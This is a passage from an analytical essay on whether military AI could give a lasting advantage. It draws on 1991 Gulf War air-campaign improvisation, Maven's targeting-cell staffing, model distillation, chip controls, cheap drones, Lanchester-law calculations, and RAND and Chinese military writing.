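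| A-10s inspect targets from 2,000 feet | Commanders doubted the Army's 99% estimate | Pilots found decoys or junk in about half the dug-in positions |
| F-16s rearm at a base 60 miles from Iraq | A tactics expert in Riyadh devised it, and the wing had it working in four days | More sorties and twice the bomb load, but no better aim |
| "Killer scouts" circle one area and direct other aircraft | One wing had begun sending four F-16s ahead to check targets and weather | Commanders thought F-16s became three or four times as effective |
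| Laser-guided bombs hit single tanks at night | Two groups in Riyadh reached the idea separately | About 50 F-111 sorties a night |
| Cockpit video serves as evidence of damage | Planners were getting almost nothing from intelligence channels | Feedback within hours, which the Army accepted for laser-guided bombs |

Crews called the attacks on single tanks "tank plinking". The idea came from Vietnam, where American aircraft had occasionally hit tanks with laser-guided bombs, and from an exercise before the war which showed that armoured vehicles were visible at night through the F-111's infrared sensor. The F-111 wing's commander reportedly resisted at first because his crews believed they survived by flying low and fast and making a single pass. He then led the two-aircraft trial himself on 5 February. The wing flew 44 such sorties the next night.

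F-15E crews had only six to eight laser pods available each day. Without any training in the technique, they worked out how an aircraft with a pod could mark targets for a partner without one, and they refined the method in discussions after each mission. On the best missions, a flight attacked 16 separate aim-points.

### What the new tactics achieved

Andrews judges the changes timely and effective. For tank plinking, the crews' videotapes are strong evidence, since they show thousands of targets bursting into flames. By 11 February the force had reached Horner's half-joking quota of 100 tanks a night.

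The total effect is much harder to judge, partly because one of the six changes altered how people counted. The Army put the Tawakalna division at 59% of its strength on 4 February and 48% ten days later. Analysts in Washington then studied photographs of the whole division and raised the estimate to 74%. The Army responded by counting only a third of A-10 pilots' claims and half of F-111 crews' claims. Just before the ground war, it estimated the Guard's three heavy divisions at 54%, 55% and 77% of their strength. The CIA estimated that three of the Guard's divisions had lost between 13% and 30% of their tanks, which implies that considerably more had survived than the Army's figures showed. The two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some of the apparent progress came from the counting.

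The counting rules also put pilots in danger. Because the Army credited A-10s and laser-guided bombs but not F-16s, commanders sent the slow A-10s deep into Iraqi-held territory, where the undamaged units were. On 15 February Iraqi defences shot down two of them, killing one pilot, and badly damaged a third. The wing commander, flying the damaged aircraft home, passed over F-16s attacking a target about 15 miles from the Saudi border.

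No one solved the problem of decoys either. Killer scouts flew with binoculars and knew their areas well, but even they often could not tell a working tank from a destroyed one or a decoy. A-10 commanders proposed finishing off one small area before moving to the next, which would have made decoys less useful, but other missions kept drawing aircraft away. Fewer than one in six of the coalition's air strikes hit the Republican Guard.

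### Routine work and improvisation

Glosson later called assembling the tasking order a "mechanical cookbook process" that modern computers and a few sergeants could have handled. He was probably right about most of it. Assigning call signs, keeping aircraft out of each other's way and checking that each strike has its escorts are problems with clear rules, and narrow software can solve them.

The tanker failure on the third day is a less clear-cut example. Planners had been matching tankers to particular strikes, down to the minute. They fixed the problem by putting tankers in set areas, where aircraft from any strike could refuel, rather than by improving the timetable. They then needed 20 to 40 fewer tankers each day. A scheduling program set up to match tankers with strikes would have kept doing so, and a person would still have had to see that the matching was unnecessary.

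In the six changes, people also put equipment to uses that nobody had planned. They used an attack aircraft for reconnaissance and press footage for intelligence. Before the war, Captain Steven Hawkins, who planned the B-52 raids, learned in a chance conversation with a U-2 pilot that the spy plane's radar could locate ground units accurately. During the war, U-2s supplied him with fresh coordinates, which he relayed to bombers already on their way.

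But some of the improvisation only made up for the staff's own failures. In November 1990 planners had wanted controllers to watch the battlefield continuously. The idea was dropped from the plan, and the killer scouts in effect revived it on the nineteenth day of the war. The Army had maps in the theatre showing Iraqi positions down to individual tanks, while F-16 pilots a few hundred miles away were searching for battalions with little more than a set of coordinates. Few people in the Air Force knew the maps existed. A shared database would have helped more here than ingenuity, so better narrow tools could have reduced the need for improvisation as well as the routine work.

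People also depended on the machines. Andrews credits the quick learning to open-minded commanders, who told their wings what to achieve and left them to work out how, and to well-trained crews with plenty of initiative. He also credits control of the air. Above 10,000 feet the coalition could try out new tactics at little risk, and nearly every crew came back to report what had happened. Guided weapons and jammers had helped to make these experiments safe, and the experiments in turn made the machines more useful.

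### A contest between two human-run forces

Iraq's commanders improvised too. Their troops lit fires beside intact vehicles so that pilots would think the vehicles had already been hit. They moved working tanks into scorched positions and replaced bombed bridges with ferries, pontoons and earth causeways. Both armies had human general intelligence, but they differed greatly in skill, and that difference is central to Biddle's account of the ground war.

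The war is therefore good evidence that narrow machines can help decide a contest between two human-run forces. It can't show how a force with narrow AI would fare against one with general AI, because neither side had anything that could think faster than a person or that a commander could copy a thousand times.

People who think narrow AI is enough can reply that a country that buys it will keep its officers, who can supply the general intelligence as they did in 1991. The inventive work took few people then. Eight pilots flew the first killer-scout missions, and two aircraft tested tank plinking. If software had taken over the tasking order, some of the 2,000 people in Riyadh could have looked for more ideas like these.

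The opposing view is that people become the limit once machines have made everything else fast. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that people must do a share h of the original work themselves and software does the rest instantly. A staff of fixed size can then raise its output by a factor of at most:

1 / h

If people keep 10% of the work, they can gain at most tenfold, however good the software becomes, and if they keep 1%, at most a hundredfold. Gaining more would require something that can do the remaining work, which is the open-ended part that requires general AI.

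### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence on how much staff work narrow AI can take over comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which matched the 2003 targeting cell in its exercises with Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps used roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000.

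The comparison doesn't establish that software removed 99% of the human work. The study doesn't define what "matching" the earlier cell meant, such as hitting as many targets per hour or being as accurate. The corps did it in exercises, where nobody was seriously trying to deceive its sensors. Probasco relied mainly on interviews with the officers, officials and contractors involved, most of whom had reason to be proud of the system. The two headcounts may also cover different things, since 20 is the size of a cell and 2,000 appears to include support staff.

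Some of the human work had also moved outside the targeting cell. At least 21 companies worked on the software in 90-day development cycles, and their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. When a change in the weather made one detection algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. At other times, operators switched off algorithms that were getting worse. This is the kind of work crews did in 1991, on a smaller scale, and a headcount of the targeting cell leaves much of it out.

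Even a tenth of the reported saving would be very large, though, and little or none of it came from general AI, since Probasco wrote before Claude reached classified networks. The comparison therefore supports the view that people with narrow tools can do far more than people without them. But it covers only the handling of urgent targets; no one in the exercises had to run a six-week air campaign or rethink one that was failing.

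The Army's next goal would leave people little time to check each target. Its leaders hope that units with Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. In a cell of 20, with one person handling each decision, everyone would have 72 seconds per decision, without a break. If two people had to agree, each would have 36 seconds. That may be enough to reject an obvious mistake in a picture, but it's hardly enough to discover that a building on an old list has become a school. Adding people or slowing down would give up some of the gain, and letting software settle the easy cases depends on the software identifying them correctly.

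### What a general planner would have to do

A language model that could write a valid tasking order for 3,000 sorties would save a staff a lot of time, but that is only the part of the work that Glosson wanted to give to computers and sergeants. The 2026 war with Iran doesn't settle whether general models can do the rest, because people limited Claude's tasks there.

The situation in late January 1991 suggests a harder test. The planner would face contradictory damage reports, an estimate that two weeks of bombing had achieved almost nothing, and a desert full of decoys. A good planner would doubt the estimate, send someone to look, and notice that the wrong aircraft were going to the wrong places because of the rules for counting tanks. The testers would need to invent a war, since any current model has been trained on accounts of the Gulf War. They would include facts that the planner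 could discover only by asking for them, and give a human staff the same problem for comparison.

General AI could not have shortened every step. Tank plinking took three days to go from an idea to full-scale use, and part of that time was spent flying a trial and looking at the results, which no AI could have assessed until the aircraft returned.

A planning system might have saved more time before the war began. Both sources of the idea, the attacks in Vietnam and the infrared exercise, were available before 17 January, but the first trial came on the twentieth day of fighting. A system with access to every exercise report and the records from Vietnam might have connected the two sooner, which could have saved nearly three weeks in a six-week war. Commanders would still have had to take the F-111s off other targets and persuade their crews to stop flying low.

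How much such a gain matters depends on the opponent. The coalition took ten days to change its tactics and up to three days to plan and fly a day's attacks. It could work at that pace because Iraq, with its aircraft grounded and its communications badly damaged, was even slower. For another war of that kind, narrow tools and a capable human staff would probably be enough. The coalition never had to fight an enemy that could change its decoys, routes and hiding places every few hours. The case for general AI is stronger against such an enemy, because a human staff would keep making good plans for a situation that had already changed.

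## Whether an AI advantage would be as exclusive

For about 24 years the United States had the only working reconnaissance-strike complex, mainly because few rivals could afford one or had a pressing need for it. Much of military AI, by contrast, comes from companies that sell to almost anyone. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security concludes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States has no discernible lead in drones or AI and will not be able to gain one. He is right about some parts of military AI, but others are much harder to copy.

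### What a rival can copy and what it has to build

| Requirement | Precision strike in 1991 | Military AI | How a rival can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core technology | Guidance kits and seekers | Models and the methods for training them | Download, buy or imitate it |
| Infrastructure | Navigation and reconnaissance satellites, radar aircraft | Data centres for large models, small onboard computers for drones | Buy it where export controls allow, otherwise build it slowly |
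| Information | Maps and target coordinates | Labelled images of military equipment, records of past operations | Mostly collect it alone |
| Integration | Links between sensors, command posts and aircraft | Links between old databases, new software and weapons | Build it alone |
| People | Trained planners and crews | Staff who can use the software and notice when it is wrong | Train them over years |

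General-purpose models are the easiest part to obtain. Scharre puts the leading Chinese models only a few months behind the American ones, and cites an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best models anyone could download were three months behind the leading ones. One reason the gap is so small is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that a rival who does this does not need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because companies have released the underlying models to the public.

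Scharre thinks distillation effectively cancels the American lead in the most advanced models. He may be overstating this, because by his own account Chinese models still trail by a few months, and a developer can only imitate a model it can query.

Distillation is less useful for copying narrow AI such as Maven's image detectors. Outsiders can't query these detectors, so a rival has to train its own. The training methods are public, but labelled pictures of the right vehicles in the right terrain are scarce. A rival may not want an exact copy anyway, because each side needs to recognise the other's equipment. A detector trained on Chinese missile launchers would be of little use to China except for learning how to fool it.

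Computer chips are the closest equivalent to the satellites of 1991, because they are costly and only a few countries can make them. If two militaries have equally good models, the one that can run its model for far more users, or over far more images, at the same time has an advantage. Scharre regards export controls on chips as the strongest tool the United States has left. But the controls depend on politics. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales to China of the H200, an advanced chip made by Nvidia, although none had been transferred by April.

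Controls on data-centre chips also do little to restrict the narrowest systems. Software that steers a drone through its last few hundred metres has to run on a small computer inside the drone, so a country can field it without a large data centre. The controls would do more to limit a general-purpose planning model that thousands of staff use all day.

Companies can also withhold their strongest models, which makes them harder to distil, so a lead in general AI could last longer than today's gap between public models suggests. Scharre mentions Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic delayed because it feared attackers would use it to break into computer systems. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimated in April 2026 that such abilities would be openly available within 12 to 18 months.

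### Cheap drones and the levelling argument

Scharre's evidence is strongest on drones. By his figures, Ukraine makes four million a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. A Pentagon programme called Replicator set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems but produced only hundreds. Small military drones grew out of hobby aircraft, a market that the Chinese company DJI dominates, so the Pentagon pays much more for American models, many of which still contain Chinese parts. The American defence industry has advanced technology, but after decades of building small numbers of very expensive weapons, it has trouble building large numbers of cheap ones.

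During the 39 days of fighting that began in February 2026, Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, and its attacks damaged or destroyed at least eight American aircraft. This is good evidence that a weaker state can now do serious harm with cheap, accurate weapons, but much weaker evidence about AI. Scharre acknowledges that most drones still fly by remote control or follow simple instructions, such as flying between set points. Weaker states narrowed the gap mostly through cheap satellite navigation, before AI had contributed much.

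The attacker's cost advantage also depends on which interceptors the defender has. In the usual comparison, a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, so the defender pays over a hundred times as much. But an American interceptor drone called Merops costs about $15,000, less than half the price of the Shahed. On a lower estimate of $7,000 per Shahed, a defender using Merops would still pay about twice as much as the attacker. In 2026 the United States had far too few cheap interceptors.

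Scharre's recommendations imply that a modest lead is still possible. He argues that restrictions on chips and distillation might stretch a lead from three months to 18, and that the armed forces should use that time to learn how to fight with AI. An 18-month lead is valuable only to an organisation that can work that quickly, and the Pentagon usually takes longer. Maven began in 2017 and became a permanent programme only in 2026. The Pentagon has sometimes moved faster in wartime. After Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half.

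### Krepinevich and the value of being first

Krepinevich's 1992 assessment gives more support to the idea of a decisive lead. In his view, large gains go to the side that first masters a new way of fighting, as Germany did before 1940, even if others own the same machines. If the same is true of AI, copying the models quickly won't protect a rival that uses them badly.

Scharre accepts much of this. He attributes Britain's early loss of its lead in aircraft carriers partly to putting the Royal Air Force, rather than the navy, in charge of naval aviation. He also cites a study by Stephen Biddle of land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which the average gap between opponents' military technology was less than three years. Most wars, then, are between sides with similar equipment, and the Gulf War was unusual. *The Autonomous Battlefield*, another Foreign Affairs essay, goes further and says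 the first militaries to change how they think about command will win future wars.

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, says that American methods of using carriers gave the United States a decisive advantage over Japan, but Krepinevich thought neither side dominated at sea as Germany had on land. His view fits the start of the war better, because Japan massed six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor in December 1941, before the US Navy had operated on that scale.

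Being first helped Germany so much partly because its opponents had misjudged what was coming. That condition is largely missing today, since the United States and China both have national programmes for military AI and officers in each country read what the other publishes. In this respect AI is closer to Krepinevich's example of nuclear weapons, which set off a race at once. One side could still find a much better method than the other, even with both searching.

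### Electricity as the better comparison

Ding and Dafoe (2021) think guided weapons are the wrong kind of precedent for AI. In *Engines of Power*, they compare AI with electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Such technologies keep improving, have varied uses in many industries, and depend on changes in other technologies. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which meant redesigning how power was distributed within the factory.

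The comparison suggests that AI's effects on armed forces would come from many uses together, including routine ones such as supply and budgeting. Some effects would come indirectly, through a more productive economy that can make more weapons. The comparison also suggests that the largest effects would arrive late.

The history of military electricity broadly fits. The first industrial generators date from the 1870s, but radar, perhaps the most important military use of electricity, was not widely used until the Second World War. Officers' concern for their status caused part of the delay. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

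Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. This forecast is based on one historical case, and they acknowledge evidence that newer technologies take less time to raise productivity. Their argument is about how long organisations take to change, so it isn't refuted by how much models have improved since 2021.

Useful advantages could also come much earlier on this timetable. The British fleet had wireless telegraphy in 1900 and a patchy worldwide radio network by 1914. Electric firing of naval guns took longer. It began in the early 1870s, and only half of Britain's battle fleet had central fire control by 1914. A limited application can therefore spread in 15 years while the technology as a whole takes half a century or more. Narrow AI for targeting could spread as quickly as naval radio did and still turn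 out to be a small part of what AI eventually does for armies.

### Whether general-purpose technology levels the field

Some scholars expect AI to narrow the gaps between militaries because of its commercial origins. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, makes this argument about narrow AI. If military algorithms closely resemble civilian ones, he argues, they will spread quickly and the first country to use them will find it hard to stay ahead. But he also considers that the most important uses might come entirely from military research, or that computing might be too expensive for all but the richest states.

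Ding and Dafoe disagree with the levelling view because a military can own a technology without being able to use it throughout its forces. They expect the advantage to go to militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry. For AI, they think a wide base of engineers matters more than star researchers or the most advanced technology.

Their test compares Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Russia was an early innovator in some respects, making good electric mines and pioneering electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans, who could read detailed Russian marching orders sent by radio, captured 100,000 men.

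Russia was also poorer than Britain, which could explain the result without any special role for electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, a narrower technology, and find that Russia stayed much closer to Britain there. This check is sensible but imperfect, because submarines of the period ran on electric motors under water and Russia depended on Germany for their diesel-electric engines, so the comparison is partly about electricity too.

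Ding and Dafoe differ little from Scharre about China. China has one of the two strongest AI industries in the world, so their theory predicts that it will keep up. They differ more from Scharre about countries without such an industry. Scharre expects every military and armed group to have access to tools like those the United States used against Iran. Ding and Dafoe's theory implies that most of them will own the tools but get limited use out of them, as Russia did with radio.

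### The four elements applied to AI

CSET's carrier example comes from an earlier forecast that tested AI against the four elements of Krepinevich's definition. The forecast found rapid but uneven technological change and some new military systems, most of them immature. It found hardly any change in operations or organisation in either the United States or China, and concluded that AI was unlikely to reshape war in the near term.

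The forecast now looks too cautious about technology and systems. Maven has over 100,000 users and has been used in a major campaign, and drones that finish an attack by themselves are in regular use in Ukraine. Methods have also changed somewhat. Scharre reports that drones cause most Russian casualties and that their constant presence has made it hard for either side to mass troops. Organisation has changed too, as Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024.

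But most of those drones have human pilots, so the change is mainly in how armies use drones, and AI is a recent addition. CSET's finding about organisation still largely holds for AI itself in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) accepts that Maven is speeding up targeting but doubts the US military can soon transform itself, especially by putting AI into physical autonomous systems.

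### RAND's four competitions

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* in January 2026. In it, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) consider how very capable AI would change four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They recommend that the United States look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

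The study starts from the assumption that AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck, according to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Narrow AI does not do that, so the study's results apply to it only where they don't depend on this assumption.

The study finds that senior leaders will still set objectives and leave local units to decide how to reach them, because each level knows things the other doesn't. If this would remain true even with unlimited intelligence, it would also remain true with narrow AI.

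The study proposes "fog of war machines", software that would manage decoys, false radio traffic and the timing of movements to make an enemy's sensor data confusing. Narrow programs could do parts of this, such as scheduling convoys for the gaps between satellite passes. Inventing a convincing deception and adapting it as the enemy reacts is closer to a task for general AI.

The study also argues that finders face a mathematical limit, because combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. The limit applies to narrow AI as much as to any other kind, but it protects hiders less than it seems to. Many NP-hard problems have approximate solutions that are good enough in practice, and a commander doesn't need a perfect picture to find a missile launcher. A shortage of information is the more serious obstacle, since reasoning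 cannot recover what the sensors never recorded.

The cyber result depends most on general abilities. Attackers need only one flaw, so, according to the study, defenders should gain if AI can write software with far fewer flaws. Writing and checking large programs for many purposes is not a bounded task, so this finding provides little evidence about narrow AI.

### When 950 cheap aircraft beat 300 good ones

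The quantity result is the most important one for the precedent, because the American advantage in 1991 rested on quality. ScienceBlog describes an example with 300 highly capable autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones. It relies on Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. Suppose that Q good aircraft face N cheap ones, that each good aircraft is E times as effective, and that k sets the pace of the battle. The losses at any moment are:

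Cheap aircraft lost = E × k × Q

Good aircraft lost = k × N

Under these rules, the difference between E × Q² and N² stays the same throughout the battle, so the side with the larger figure wins. With E = 9, the figure is 9 × 300² = 810,000 for the good aircraft and 950² = 902,500 for the cheap ones. The cheap force destroys all 300 opponents and has about 304 aircraft left, which is the square root of the difference.

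The cheap force wins narrowly. It needs just over 900 aircraft to win, and it would lose if the better aircraft were 10.1 times as effective instead of nine. ScienceBlog's remark that the swarm wins every time is true of the formula but would not be true of real battles, which involve some luck.

The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy and that survivors move on to new targets. If the battle breaks up into separate duels, or both sides fire blindly into an area, Lanchester's linear law fits better. The comparison is then between E × Q (2,700) and N (950), and the good aircraft win with about 194 of their 300 left.

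ScienceBlog says that each fighter can kill nine enemies for every loss, but in the square-law battle the fighters destroy only about 646 aircraft while losing 300, or about 2.2 per loss. If they achieved nine to one, they would win. The 9 must mean that each fighter destroys opponents nine times as fast as an enemy aircraft does, which is a weaker advantage when the fighters are badly outnumbered.

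The choice of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51. Under the square law, three times as many P-51s would have been enough to cancel it. The study treats nine to one as about the most that quality can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. The advantage can be much larger against a less sophisticated one. At 73 Easting, an American troop with 21 armoured vehicles hit 69 Iraqi ones. If all 69 had fought at once, the Americans would have needed to be nearly 11 times as effective just to break even under the square law, and they lost almost nothing.

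In this example, AI lowers the cost of a fighter by removing the need for a pilot. The study estimates that a robotic fighter would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. A side that needs three times as many aircraft would then spend about 64% as much as its opponent. Under the linear law, it would need nine times as many and spend almost twice as much. The saving also assumes that the cheap aircraft are at least one-ninth as effective as the crewed ones, which nobody has tested in combat.

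Flying an aircraft in combat is a bounded task, so this result could apply to narrow AI even though the study assumed more capable AI. That would reverse part of the precedent, because guided weapons let a smaller force destroy a larger one with few losses, while narrow AI may favor the country that can build the most machines. At present that is more likely to be China than the United States.

### What Chinese military writing suggests

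China calls the military use of AI "intelligentization" and treats it as the stage after mechanised equipment and digital networks. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, examines more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in outlets linked to the Chinese military. Their main subject was kill chains. The military's official newspaper alone ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen them, and other articles covered supply and maintenance. One professor at a military university wrote of creating "a new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

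China is therefore working on the same applications as the United States, and its officers clearly don't need a demonstration to persuade them. But the articles also acknowledge Chinese weaknesses, including too little data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who don't understand AI well. They raise concerns about hidden flaws in software and about systems that show a commander only what fits existing beliefs.

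These admissions are more believable than the ambitions, since officers seldom gain by criticizing their own service, although some may be arguing for larger budgets. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not match what units do. Soviet military writing of the 1980s presents the same problem, but the Soviet Union couldn't build what its theorists described, whereas China can make the drones, the missiles and most of the software.

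The shortage of data could give the United States an advantage. China has not fought a major war since 1979, while the United States has years of combat footage and recent experience of using AI in a large campaign. But much of the footage shows deserts and towns in the Middle East and Africa, and Maven's early models did badly in unfamiliar terrain. American staff's experience of working with the software should be more useful in a war over Taiwan than the footage.

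China can also reduce an American lead in AI without matching American systems. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data into an opponent's systems, and to swamp those systems with noise. These methods are the counterpart of Russia's jamming of GPS-guided shells and may be nearly as cheap.

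How well deception works against AI detectors will depend on how fast each side adapts. The companies behind Maven worked in 90-day development cycles during the US Army's exercises. If updates came only at the end of each cycle, an enemy who introduced a new disguise every month would stay ahead. Engineers working beside the troops could respond sooner if someone noticed the detector was failing. Chinese units have practised deception only in training, so nobody knows how they would do against a real opponent.

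An American lead over China in the models themselves would probably last months, or perhaps a year and a half if companies withheld their best ones and chip controls remained effective. A lead in integrating models with sensors, weapons and staff could last longer. Maven took nine years to get from sorting drone video to supporting a campaign on the scale of the Iran war. China began years ago and can learn from the American example, so it should need less than nine more years. Two to seven years seems a reasonable guess for the integration lead, compared with 24 for the reconnaissance-strike complex.

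### Which features of the precedent carry over

The precision-strike precedent applies best to AI when the opponent is weak. A country with a large AI industry, experienced staff and control of the air should be able to defeat another badly prepared army roughly as the coalition defeated Iraq's, and such an army could not fix its problems by downloading a model. Krepinevich's emphasis on methods also applies to AI. If both sides have similar software, the army that uses it better should gain more, as both he and Scharre would expect.

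An AI advantage would probably not be as exclusive as the long American near-monopoly on precision strike. That near-monopoly depended on a costly targeting network, parts of which narrow AI lets a country do without. Scharre describes Ukrainian drones that fly up to 600 miles without GPS by matching what their cameras see to stored satellite pictures. The Tomahawk did something similar in 1991, but only a rich state could afford the missiles and the maps. Drones like these still can't follow a moving ship across an ocean, because someone has to find the ship and keep track of it. For fixed targets such as air bases, though, AI gives poorer countries a substitute for some of the satellites that once protected the American lead.
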